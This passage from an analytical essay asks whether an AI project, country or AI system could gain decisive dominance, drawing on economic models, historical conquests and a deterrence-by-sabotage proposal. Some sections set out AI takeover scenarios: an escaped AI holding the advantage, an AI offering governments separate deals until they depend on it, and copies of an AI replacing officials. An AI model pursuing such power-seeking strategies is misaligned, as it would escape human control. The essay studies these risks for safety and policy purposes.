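|---|---|---|
| Design of AI systems | Too varied for one system's improvements to work in another | Similar enough to trade code and methods |
| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| New research | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
| Main source of a system's improvement | Its own work | The whole economy of AI developers |
| Biggest gains | Late and sudden | Gradual, in many places at once |

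These conditions are currently mixed. The leading developers build fairly similar systems, which helps ideas spread, but there are only a few of them and they keep much of their research private.

Yudkowsky adds that a big enough jump would outweigh everything else in the table. If some trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, rivals would be unlikely to find it in those same five seconds. He calls this example too extreme even for him, but it shows that much of the disagreement is about the size of individual discoveries.

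Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and became stronger than its predecessors, looked much more like his forecast than like Hanson's. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate, just as we can learn little about the usual size of earthquakes from a single large one. As a broader test, he proposed looking at citations. In most fields of research they follow nearly the same pattern, in which many papers get few citations and a few get very many. If progress in AI came in unusually large pieces, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

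Hanson himself conceded that this test could mislead, because citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field. The pattern would then be the same whether the best paper was slightly or enormously better than the next. One of his readers objected that many small improvements can also add up to a sudden jump in power. The advances that led to the first atomic bomb produced no explosion separately, but together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT.

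If progress spread evenly among AI developers, no single one would dominate, but people would not necessarily be protected. Yudkowsky notes that human brains can't download a better algorithm. AI systems would get a higher return from trading with one another than from helping people keep up, unless some of them wanted to help.

### Staying ahead by hoarding ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a project could gain such an advantage without out-producing the world. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast of a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain the advantage at 30 per cent or more.

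Kokotajlo begins with the claim that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could shoot down planes from a generation earlier until their ammunition ran out. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months should be enough. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian. The 30-year figure may also be too low, because winning a sea battle is much easier than occupying a continent.

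He explains that a project could get such a lead by keeping its own innovations secret while using everything that others publish. Suppose ten projects each have 10 useful ideas a year, and nine publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After five years, the nine have 450 ideas each and the secretive project has 500, even though it produced only a tenth of the ideas. If having more ideas also makes a project faster at finding new ones, the gap will widen.

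Kokotajlo gives two reasons to think that a project could keep its secrets long enough:

- Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
- AI projects can survive for years without selling much. When he wrote, DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company was paying.

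Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks far more than a single project does.

Christiano disputed the point about money in the comments. He argued that a company that lets others use its technology gets paid and can spend the money on further research. A company that hoards its technology has less to spend, and in an economy growing this fast, investors rich enough to fund it one year might not be the next. He accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. A company might avoid the funding problem by selling the use of an AI while keeping its workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could also avoid it by taxing the whole booming economy to fund a secret project.

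### The mistake in Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo later added a note saying the original argument had "made a big mistake". In a review of his own post, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

In the example above, the tenth project is 50 ideas ahead, and the others publish 90 a year, so they need about seven months to reach where it is now. If everyone becomes 10 times faster, the others publish 900 a year and the lead shrinks to 20 days, even though nobody has stolen anything. Kokotajlo had assumed that a project could keep a three-year lead while progress accelerated. He now thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

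He compares the projects to cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If the projects keep all their ideas secret, each car runs on its own engine. The distance between two identical cars grows as they speed up, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly while their speed grows a great deal, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

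The share of the world's research done inside the leading project therefore matters a great deal. A rough way to estimate its effect is to calculate how long a project would need to gain a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old pace, if it started level with the others and kept all its ideas secret while everyone else published.

| Share of the world's ideas that the project produces | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
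|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 per cent | 7 years | 0.7 years |

The figures leave out leaks, which would lengthen these times, and the extra speed a project gets from its own ideas, which would shorten them. Still, they fit Kokotajlo's conclusion in his review. He no longer thought his argument worked in general, and saw a strong automatic force against dominance whenever many projects share in the progress. But he thought that if one company did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a rapid change lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to become dominant.

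One reader asked whether the number of ideas might matter more than the number of months. Twenty days could matter a lot if someone developed a new kind of weapon in that time. Kokotajlo agreed that his model was "a bit janky" on this point and hoped someone would find a better one.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson leaves war and sabotage aside and considers only whether the leading country could come to make up nearly the whole world economy by growing peacefully. He describes his answer as speculative.

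Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so countries with the same growth rate have kept the same relative size. Davidson expects growth rates to keep rising once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. At present a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly, but it could then use that output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

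He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the size of an economy at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds back into growth (it has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's *k*). The equation means that an economy's growth rate is always proportional to its size, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.01 and two economies that start at 2 and 1, the results are as follows.

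| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

Like Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, the equation breaks down, here at time 50, when the larger economy becomes infinite. The smaller economy would only have reached size 2 by then. It follows the same path as the larger one, always 50 units of time behind, like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp. Although this lag stays constant, the gap in size grows without limit.

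### The need for half of the world's output

Davidson thinks that a group of countries trading freely would grow as one large economy. Suppose a leader starts with an output of 2 and three other countries start with 1 each, so the leader has 40 per cent of the total. If the three don't trade, the leader's share rises to about 94 per cent by time 49. If they form a single trading bloc, the bloc starts at 3 and grows faster than the leader. By time 30 the bloc has reached 30 and the leader only 5. A leader with less than half of world output can therefore outgrow the others only while they don't trade as a bloc.

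The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise that share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now about one to three, by eight gives roughly this figure.) However, Britain's rise took generations, and its rivals used that time to industrialise. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could outgrow the rest as a bloc. He thinks China might pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial expansion.

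Producing more than half of world output would not make a country self-sufficient. No country can make advanced chips alone, and one that cut itself off would have to rediscover everything known to firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson supposes that an abrupt end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share, and its output would soon recover if it then doubled every year or even every week. The leader might not even have to stop trading, since threatening to do so could win it terms that preserved its lead.

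This reasoning holds only if the losses are about equal. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' only to half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20. The leader might well lose more, since the others would include the makers of the chips and machines its AI depends on. Davidson considers gradual separation more plausible than a sudden break.

A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a worrying precedent, because a majority of its members could later leave the others behind in the same way. Bostrom's conspirators had the same reason to fear one another. Davidson doubts this precedent would stop a bloc. A common belief such as democracy might hold it together, and a single country has a government that can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. He also mentions that AI might help members make promises they could not break.

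### Whether the leader's technology would spread

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is much easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. He says the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it, with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more computing power to answer. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its output, a method known as distillation. A robot or a phone is even harder to protect, because a buyer can take it apart.

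The leader's own companies would probably spread its technology. An American AI would be worth much more with factories, raw materials and people to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would use it to make better robots with the machines they already had. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. A ban on such sales would cost the American companies a lot of money and might hand the business to Chinese competitors.

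Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized a government might also do it, since it could ban profitable sales without having to persuade anyone. He is unsure whether a country would make the effort and whether it would work.

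Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments under Davidson's article, arguing that people copy at human speed. If one country advances 100 times faster than normal, it makes 50 years of ordinary progress in six months. If engineers abroad need six months to take apart a new machine and make their own, their copy will be hopelessly out of date. Like Bostrom, he also expected secrets to be much safer once AI systems did the work.

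Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but expected that others would be months behind. Davidson granted that a six-month lead could be huge during an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. But he expected the software explosion to run out eventually. Other countries would then get AI that was about as good, and they could catch up if the leader still needed years to build up its industry.

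This moves the dispute from software to factories. Kokotajlo thought the leader could have more than half of the world's useful industry within about six months, because superintelligent systems would design robots that reproduced very quickly. Davidson thought that was possible but far from certain. He added that companies with rare skills could bargain. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits from a leader that needed it, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that the leader might poach ASML's suppliers and staff, or steal its data. Davidson thought such firms already guarded against theft, and that starting again with the suppliers would take many months.

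Kokotajlo first claimed that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it was six months ahead. He conceded while working through the example that if Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had over ten times as much, the United States would catch up fairly quickly. A lead in ideas helps a country much less if it doesn't also have a large share of the hardware.

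### Doubts about a decisive lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the first country to build advanced AI would dominate the rest. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. To dominate its rivals, a country might need to reach level 30 while they were still at level 15, and nobody knows whether a gap like that could open up. People who want to win the race seem to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead would be enough. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build however clever the designer is.

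Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why rivals might stay close to the leader. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each advance, while its followers can learn from its models. A rival state could also sabotage the leader or steal its model. Security experts rank protection on five levels, the highest of which can withstand the most capable states' best efforts. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and to need far more than a few months to reach four or five. A thief would still need the computers to run a stolen model and the skill to improve it. They also allow that AI might improve its makers' defences, or that more efficient algorithms could let a leader escape the diminishing returns.

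They also argue, to people who expect an intelligence explosion, that a country keeps its advantage only while it controls its AI, and that a very rapid explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but it doesn't give us reason to expect power to stay divided, because an AI that escaped from the leading country could have the advantage itself.

### Resources in space

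Even a very large economic lead might be temporary. Davidson expects that a leader would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and that its growth would then slow and other countries would catch up.

The leader might avoid this by using its lead to take resources that nobody could later copy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology made the rest usable and there was enough raw material, output could increase about a billionfold. A country that had 90 per cent of the world's output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would have turned a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources.

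It is less clear whether this could make a country dominant in the first place. If a country with 60 per cent of output could take only 60 per cent of the new resources, its share would not change, but it would grow if the country arrived first and could keep others out. Davidson considers this plausible but does not try to settle the question. Other countries would have good reason to object before the leader got there, though he suggests the leader might persuade them not to by credibly promising to respect their independence.

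A country that outgrew the others might still be unable to rule them. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with this, but he thought an economic lead as large as the one he described would bring a technological lead that could eventually defeat those weapons.

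### Whether one company could do it

A company could control its sales more tightly than a country can, so less of its technology would spread, but it would start with far fewer other resources. According to Davidson, it would first have to become the only supplier of the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital before a competitor caught up.

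The world's stock of such capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. Davidson supposes that the company gets $1 trillion worth and has nine months to multiply it. If this capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. He had estimated that the doubling time just after AGI arrives would be about a year, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years.

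He later decided that the company would not need its very fast robots as early as he had assumed. It would need them only by the end of the software explosion, when its AI would be far more capable. In the comments he described what he now saw as the most likely version, in which the company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital. To pass $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double nearly eleven times, or once every 17 days. He thought success was more plausible than before, but would still bet against it. The government would have strong reasons to intervene throughout this time, since the company could turn that much industry into military power.

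### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

All the fastest scenarios assume that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. Evidence that it has started to do so can be misleading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) distinguishes feedback loops from "self-sustaining acceleration", which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever people use a technology to help improve it. AI has had such loops for a long time, as have most other technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

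Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that a leader could outgrow everyone else combined, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI capability also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, even if AI does all the research.

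*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) models this comparison between the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. In the model, AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for instance because researchers are already very productive. So when a company reports that AI now writes most of its software, it has shown that a feedback loop exists, but not that the loop can keep accelerating by itself. Testing that would require knowing how fast progress would be if the company stopped adding staff and computers, but the leading companies keep adding both.

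The model also bears on Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. When organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. For example, a company's own discoveries might speed up its research by a factor of 1.3 for each doubling of capability, which is too little to sustain acceleration if the work needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 1.5. With its competitors' discoveries as well, the factor might be 1.7, and progress would accelerate for all of them. A company that had to rely on its own discoveries would slow down. A company could still gain by hoarding its discoveries while the others went on publishing, but they would have less and less reason to publish.

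### Why public models are a poor guide to the real lead

The gap between two companies' best public models is the easiest lead to measure. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so a follower needed about four months to produce a comparable kind of model. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, a four-month lead would be enough to dominate the world only if progress were about 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The example comes from a time when people still did most of the research, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a follower could copy a leader whose research was largely automated.

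Release dates can make a lead look shorter or longer than it is. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a rival finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The public sees a gap of three months, but the real gap is seven. If the rival had instead finished its model in March and spent six months testing it, the real gap would be only two months.

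A company could also permanently keep its best model to itself and use it for research. Rivals could not distil a model they had no access to, so secrecy would help preserve the company's lead as well as hide it. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the period of rapid change. Outsiders comparing only public models at that point might think the leader had stalled and its competitors were catching up.

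Governments could better judge how far ahead a company is by requiring companies to report what their unreleased models can do, how much computing power they devote to research, and how much of that research AI does. Inspectors would have to check the reports, because a company hoping to dominate would have a strong incentive to understate its lead, and one seeking investors might exaggerate it.

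## Whether coalitions have stopped would-be conquerors

Knowing how far ahead a leader is helps only if others then act to stop it. Balance-of-power theory, one of the most influential ideas in international relations, predicts that they will. No higher authority protects states, so when one comes close to dominating the rest, the others should ally against it, strengthen themselves or copy the methods that made it strong. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this would happen wherever states compete without a common ruler and want to survive.

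Many scholars also expect conquest to become harder as it goes on. An army loses strength the farther it marches from home, and the conqueror has to govern people who don't want him as their ruler. At some point, each new province takes more resources to hold than it provides.

### The theory outside Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory mainly from the history of modern Europe, where every bid to rule the continent has failed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) applies it to eight cases from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include ancient Assyria, India and China, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome, the Americas around the time of the European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The results contradict the claim that power generally tends toward balance. A companion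 book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the usual outcome in these cases as "hegemony, not balance".

A hegemon, as they use the word, controls other states' foreign policy but may leave them their own governments. They also count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it. None of these empires ruled the world, and even Rome had the Parthian Empire on its eastern border. Their results are therefore good evidence that threatened states often fail to stop a leader, but not that leaders usually eliminate all opposition.

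Kaufman and colleagues consider several reasons besides free riding why balancing might fail. States close to the leading state may submit because resistance looks hopeless, while others may join it for a share of the spoils. It can be hard to tell which state is the real threat, and an alliance against the old dominant power may clear the way for a new one. Copying the leading state's reforms is also difficult, because people who benefit from the existing arrangements will resist them.

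A conqueror gets stronger with each war if it can govern and tax the territory it takes. Otherwise, it will spend its strength holding down rebels. Expansion may also bring an empire into contact with new opponents, which can help restore a balance of power.

The theory fits Europe better, but only for some kinds of leading power. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers regularly combined against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they found that coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer. These coalitions were fewer and smaller when sea power was more concentrated, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers mostly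 want access to markets, so other great powers are less afraid of losing territory to them.

A review of four books on balance-of-power theory, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concludes that the evidence refutes the theory's stronger versions. A weaker version might hold, but it would no longer predict that states' efforts to create a balance will produce one.

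### How Qin conquered its rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares ancient China, where one state conquered all the others, with early modern Europe, where none did. She also wrote the chapter on China in the companion book, so her comparison helps explain one of the eight results but doesn't add an independent one.

For about three centuries after 656 BCE, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Wu, Wei and Qi each became dangerously strong, then overreached or ran into determined opponents. Qin, on the western edge, was weaker than the other great powers and had lost important land to Wei.

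From 356 BCE Qin's rulers reorganised the country for war. They replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and built an administration that reached individual households. They gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land for victories and faced torture or death for desertion. Other states had tried many of these reforms, but Qin carried them further. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms, of which Qin started 11. Between 356 and 221 BCE Qin started 51 of 95 such wars, and won 47 of those 51.

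Statesmen in the other six kingdoms understood the danger from Qin and had a name, *hezong*, for the policy of uniting against it. Yet the kingdoms responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat Qin without doing lasting damage. The six also fought one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. For a long time Qi looked like the greater threat, and Qin encouraged others to unite against it. When an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, Qin became the obvious danger, but by then most of its opponents were badly weakened.

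Qin's rulers were also very good at keeping their opponents apart. In 312 BCE the king of Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks without Qi's help and lost both. The only alliance with a single commander defeated Qin in 247 BCE. Qin's agents then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne of Wei. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

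Qin also slaughtered defeated troops in large numbers so that the losers could not recover. By 257 BCE it held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui thinks the other six states combined could no longer match it, though she warns that such comparisons of strength don't determine the outcome. She considers unification more or less inevitable only after the alliance of 247 BCE collapsed. Qin then conquered the six one by one between 230 and 221 BCE. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BCE, after heavy taxes and forced labour drove its subjects to revolt, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire.

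### Why Europe's conquerors failed

In Hui's view, Europe stayed divided partly because its early would-be conquerors were bad at conquest. France and the Habsburgs relied on mercenaries, expensive loans and the sale of public offices. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late, and men who had bought offices pocketed much of the revenue. Both powers were often close to bankruptcy and could rarely hold what they won. Hui quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who compared them to two "punch-drunk boxers", too exhausted to defeat each other.

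The French Revolution ended many of these practices. France introduced universal conscription, reformed its taxes and promoted people on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But these changes came so suddenly that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's reforms had looked fairly ordinary at first. Napoleon also needed allies. Half of the 600,000 men he mobilised against Russia in 1812 came from other countries. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own population, even though France probably had more people than all the warring Chinese states together. Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies and turned on Napoleon, and Britain could afford to pay his allies to desert him.

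Some scholars say that overexpansion defeated Napoleon, and that balancing had little to do with it. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies as well as enemies, so the question is why Qin succeeded despite doing this. She also rejects geography and weapons as explanations. China had mountain ranges and great rivers, and she finds it hard to believe that swords and spears favoured the attacker while artillery favoured the defender.

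Hui's answer on geography is incomplete, because no rival of Qin had a refuge as safe as Britain's. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that powers from the edge of the European system, especially Russia and the United States, kept restoring its balance. Another explanation is that the Chinese states shared more culture, which made them easier to merge. Hui answers that European states also shared a civilisation. Two cases are too few to settle how much each difference mattered.

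### Why the order of the wars matters

Hitler's Germany also lost to a coalition, but the coalition came together late. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States entered the war that December. By then Germany had defeated Poland and France.

A standard formula for contests shows why such delays help a conqueror. If one side has strength *a* and the other has strength *b*, the first side's chance of winning is

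*p* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

Because strengths are squared, a side twice as strong as its opponent is four times as likely to win as to lose. Suppose again that a leader has 40 units of strength and three rivals have 20 each. Against all three united, the leader's chance of winning is 1,600 / (1,600 + 3,600), or about 31 per cent. If it fights them one at a time and adds each loser's strength to its own, its chance of winning all three fights is much higher.

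| War | Leader's strength | Rival's strength | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 80 per cent |
| Second | 60 | 20 | 90 per cent |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 94 per cent |

The leader wins all three wars about 68 per cent of the time. If the two survivors unite as soon as the first rival falls, their combined strength is 40 against the leader's 60, and the leader's overall chance of winning is still about 55 per cent. If the leader gains no strength from its victories and the rivals never unite, its chance is about 51 per cent.

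These figures only illustrate the effect of timing. They leave out the leader's own losses, and the result depends on how much an advantage in strength matters.

| Power to which the formula raises each side's strength | Chance against all three united | Chance against all three in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 2 | 31 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 3 | 23 per cent | 84 per cent |

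In the first row, the leader gains nothing by fighting its rivals separately. Dividing them helps only if a stronger side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the total strength. In that case, rivals who wait to see which of them is defeated first may give up most of the protection their numbers could have given them.

### Local allies in the Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell to a besieging army that was mostly indigenous. Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had never managed to subdue, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Other cities changed sides as Aztec power weakened. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, he recovered in Tlaxcala, and without that refuge his campaign might well have failed.

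Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many peoples the Incas had conquered were willing to help the Spanish.

Historians also point to Spanish weapons and to disease. Steel, horses and guns gave the Spaniards a large advantage in open battle, but a few hundred men could not have occupied countries of millions by themselves. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac and a great many of his subjects, but it killed the Spaniards' allies too, so it doesn't by itself explain who won. The weapons also made the Spaniards worth having as allies, and the epidemics disrupted the governments that might have organised resistance.

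The Tlaxcalans fought for their own reasons and were probably not trying to put Spain in charge of Mexico. Like some of Qin's neighbours, they helped remove a familiar enemy and then came under the rule of a stronger power. They had little way of knowing how many more Spaniards would follow.

Spain had much less success against the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central ruler to capture and stayed independent throughout Spanish rule. This fits Hui's observation that a state with a central administration is easier to take over, because the conqueror can use the government already in place. A small group of AI systems with human allies, as Karnofsky imagines, might likewise find it easier to capture a centralised government than to control thousands of separate communities.

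### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The monopoly didn't give the United States control of the world, or even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

One explanation is restraint, of the kind Eisenhower expressed. Another is that the bomb was less decisive than it seemed. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and Soviet troops might have overrun much of western Europe while American bombers attacked Soviet cities. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 of those cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender.

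Weakness can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, because by 1953 it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviets. The early years are therefore better evidence that a revolutionary weapon may not be enough for conquest, and the later years are better evidence that a government may choose not to use a great advantage.

No broad coalition formed against the United States during its nuclear monopoly. Canada and much of western Europe joined it in NATO in April 1949 because they feared the Soviet Union more. As Levy and Thompson would expect, many states preferred to side with a leader that seemed to want trade and allies more than their territory. The Soviet Union restored some balance mainly by building its own bomb, with help from spies. A country trying to catch up with an AI leader might have to do the same with few allies.

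### What carries over to AI

Governments could easily fail in the same ways as Qin's opponents. They would still be tempted to leave resistance to others, and an AI system or a state armed with AI could offer each of them a separate deal. It might promise one government new medicines and another protection from a hated neighbour. If it sold AI services and claimed no territory, it might also seem more like a sea power than like Napoleon, and its customers would have reason to stay on good terms with it. By the time it started giving them orders, they might depend on it too heavily to resist.

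Other parts of the comparison are much weaker. Qin and its rivals were human societies with similar abilities, so the rivals could in principle have copied its reforms. An AI's rivals might be unable to copy it if it were far better than anything they had. None of these cases involves an opponent that thought much better or faster than everyone else, so they can't show whether greater numbers would make up for that advantage.

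Distance and administration limited every earlier conqueror. An AI could send copies of itself across the world in minutes, and the copies could do the work of the officials that Napoleon lacked. The copies would help much less with moving robots or guarding power stations, which would still take time and equipment.

Earlier conquerors also depended on their subjects, which is why a revolt could destroy the Qin dynasty. Automation could remove this dependence, as Ball fears. But until automation was complete, an AI leader would still need many people's work, and they could withdraw it as Napoleon's allies withdrew their troops.

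Europe's balance also depended on powers at its edge that a conqueror could not easily reach. Today's international system covers the whole Earth, so no new state can arrive from outside to rescue the others. Any coalition against an AI leader would have to consist of states within its reach.

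## Whether states could stop a leader before it dominates

States within a leader's reach would have their best chance of stopping it before it finished its AI. They could threaten to wreck the project, or agree with the leader that nobody would race to build such an AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a great power would have reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait for it to succeed. The rival could lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate to everyone else. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to start such a project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to strike because the other could still destroy it in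 return.

They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic attacks:

1. Spies break into the developers' phones and messages to find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres or their power plants.
5. The attackers strike many data centres at once, or threaten other things that the leader values.

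Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers would probably not need to go beyond cyberattacks. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, so the developers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment programme. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Stuxnet destroyed machines and delayed the programme, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

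A leader could try to protect its computers by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and be very hard to enlarge later. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to leave their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation.

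A leader might protect its project better by spreading the work among many ordinary-looking sites, since rivals can't sabotage what they can't find. At present, satellites can easily spot the construction of the enormous data centres that the largest training runs need. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that training across scattered sites could change this, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could protect a site's secrets by examining its code and reporting only whether it complied with the rules, but somebody would still have to know which sites to inspect.

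### Red lines and escalation

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but the research that threats of sabotage are meant to deter is harder to identify, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. They also want the great powers to spell out in advance what each would do at every step of the escalation ladder.

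States would have to draw the line for intervening early enough to leave time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research entirely on their own, which they think could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, if a government took six months to notice, check and decide, it would face AI that had advanced by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. But an earlier line might also catch companies that only use AI to help their researchers, as the leading ones already do.

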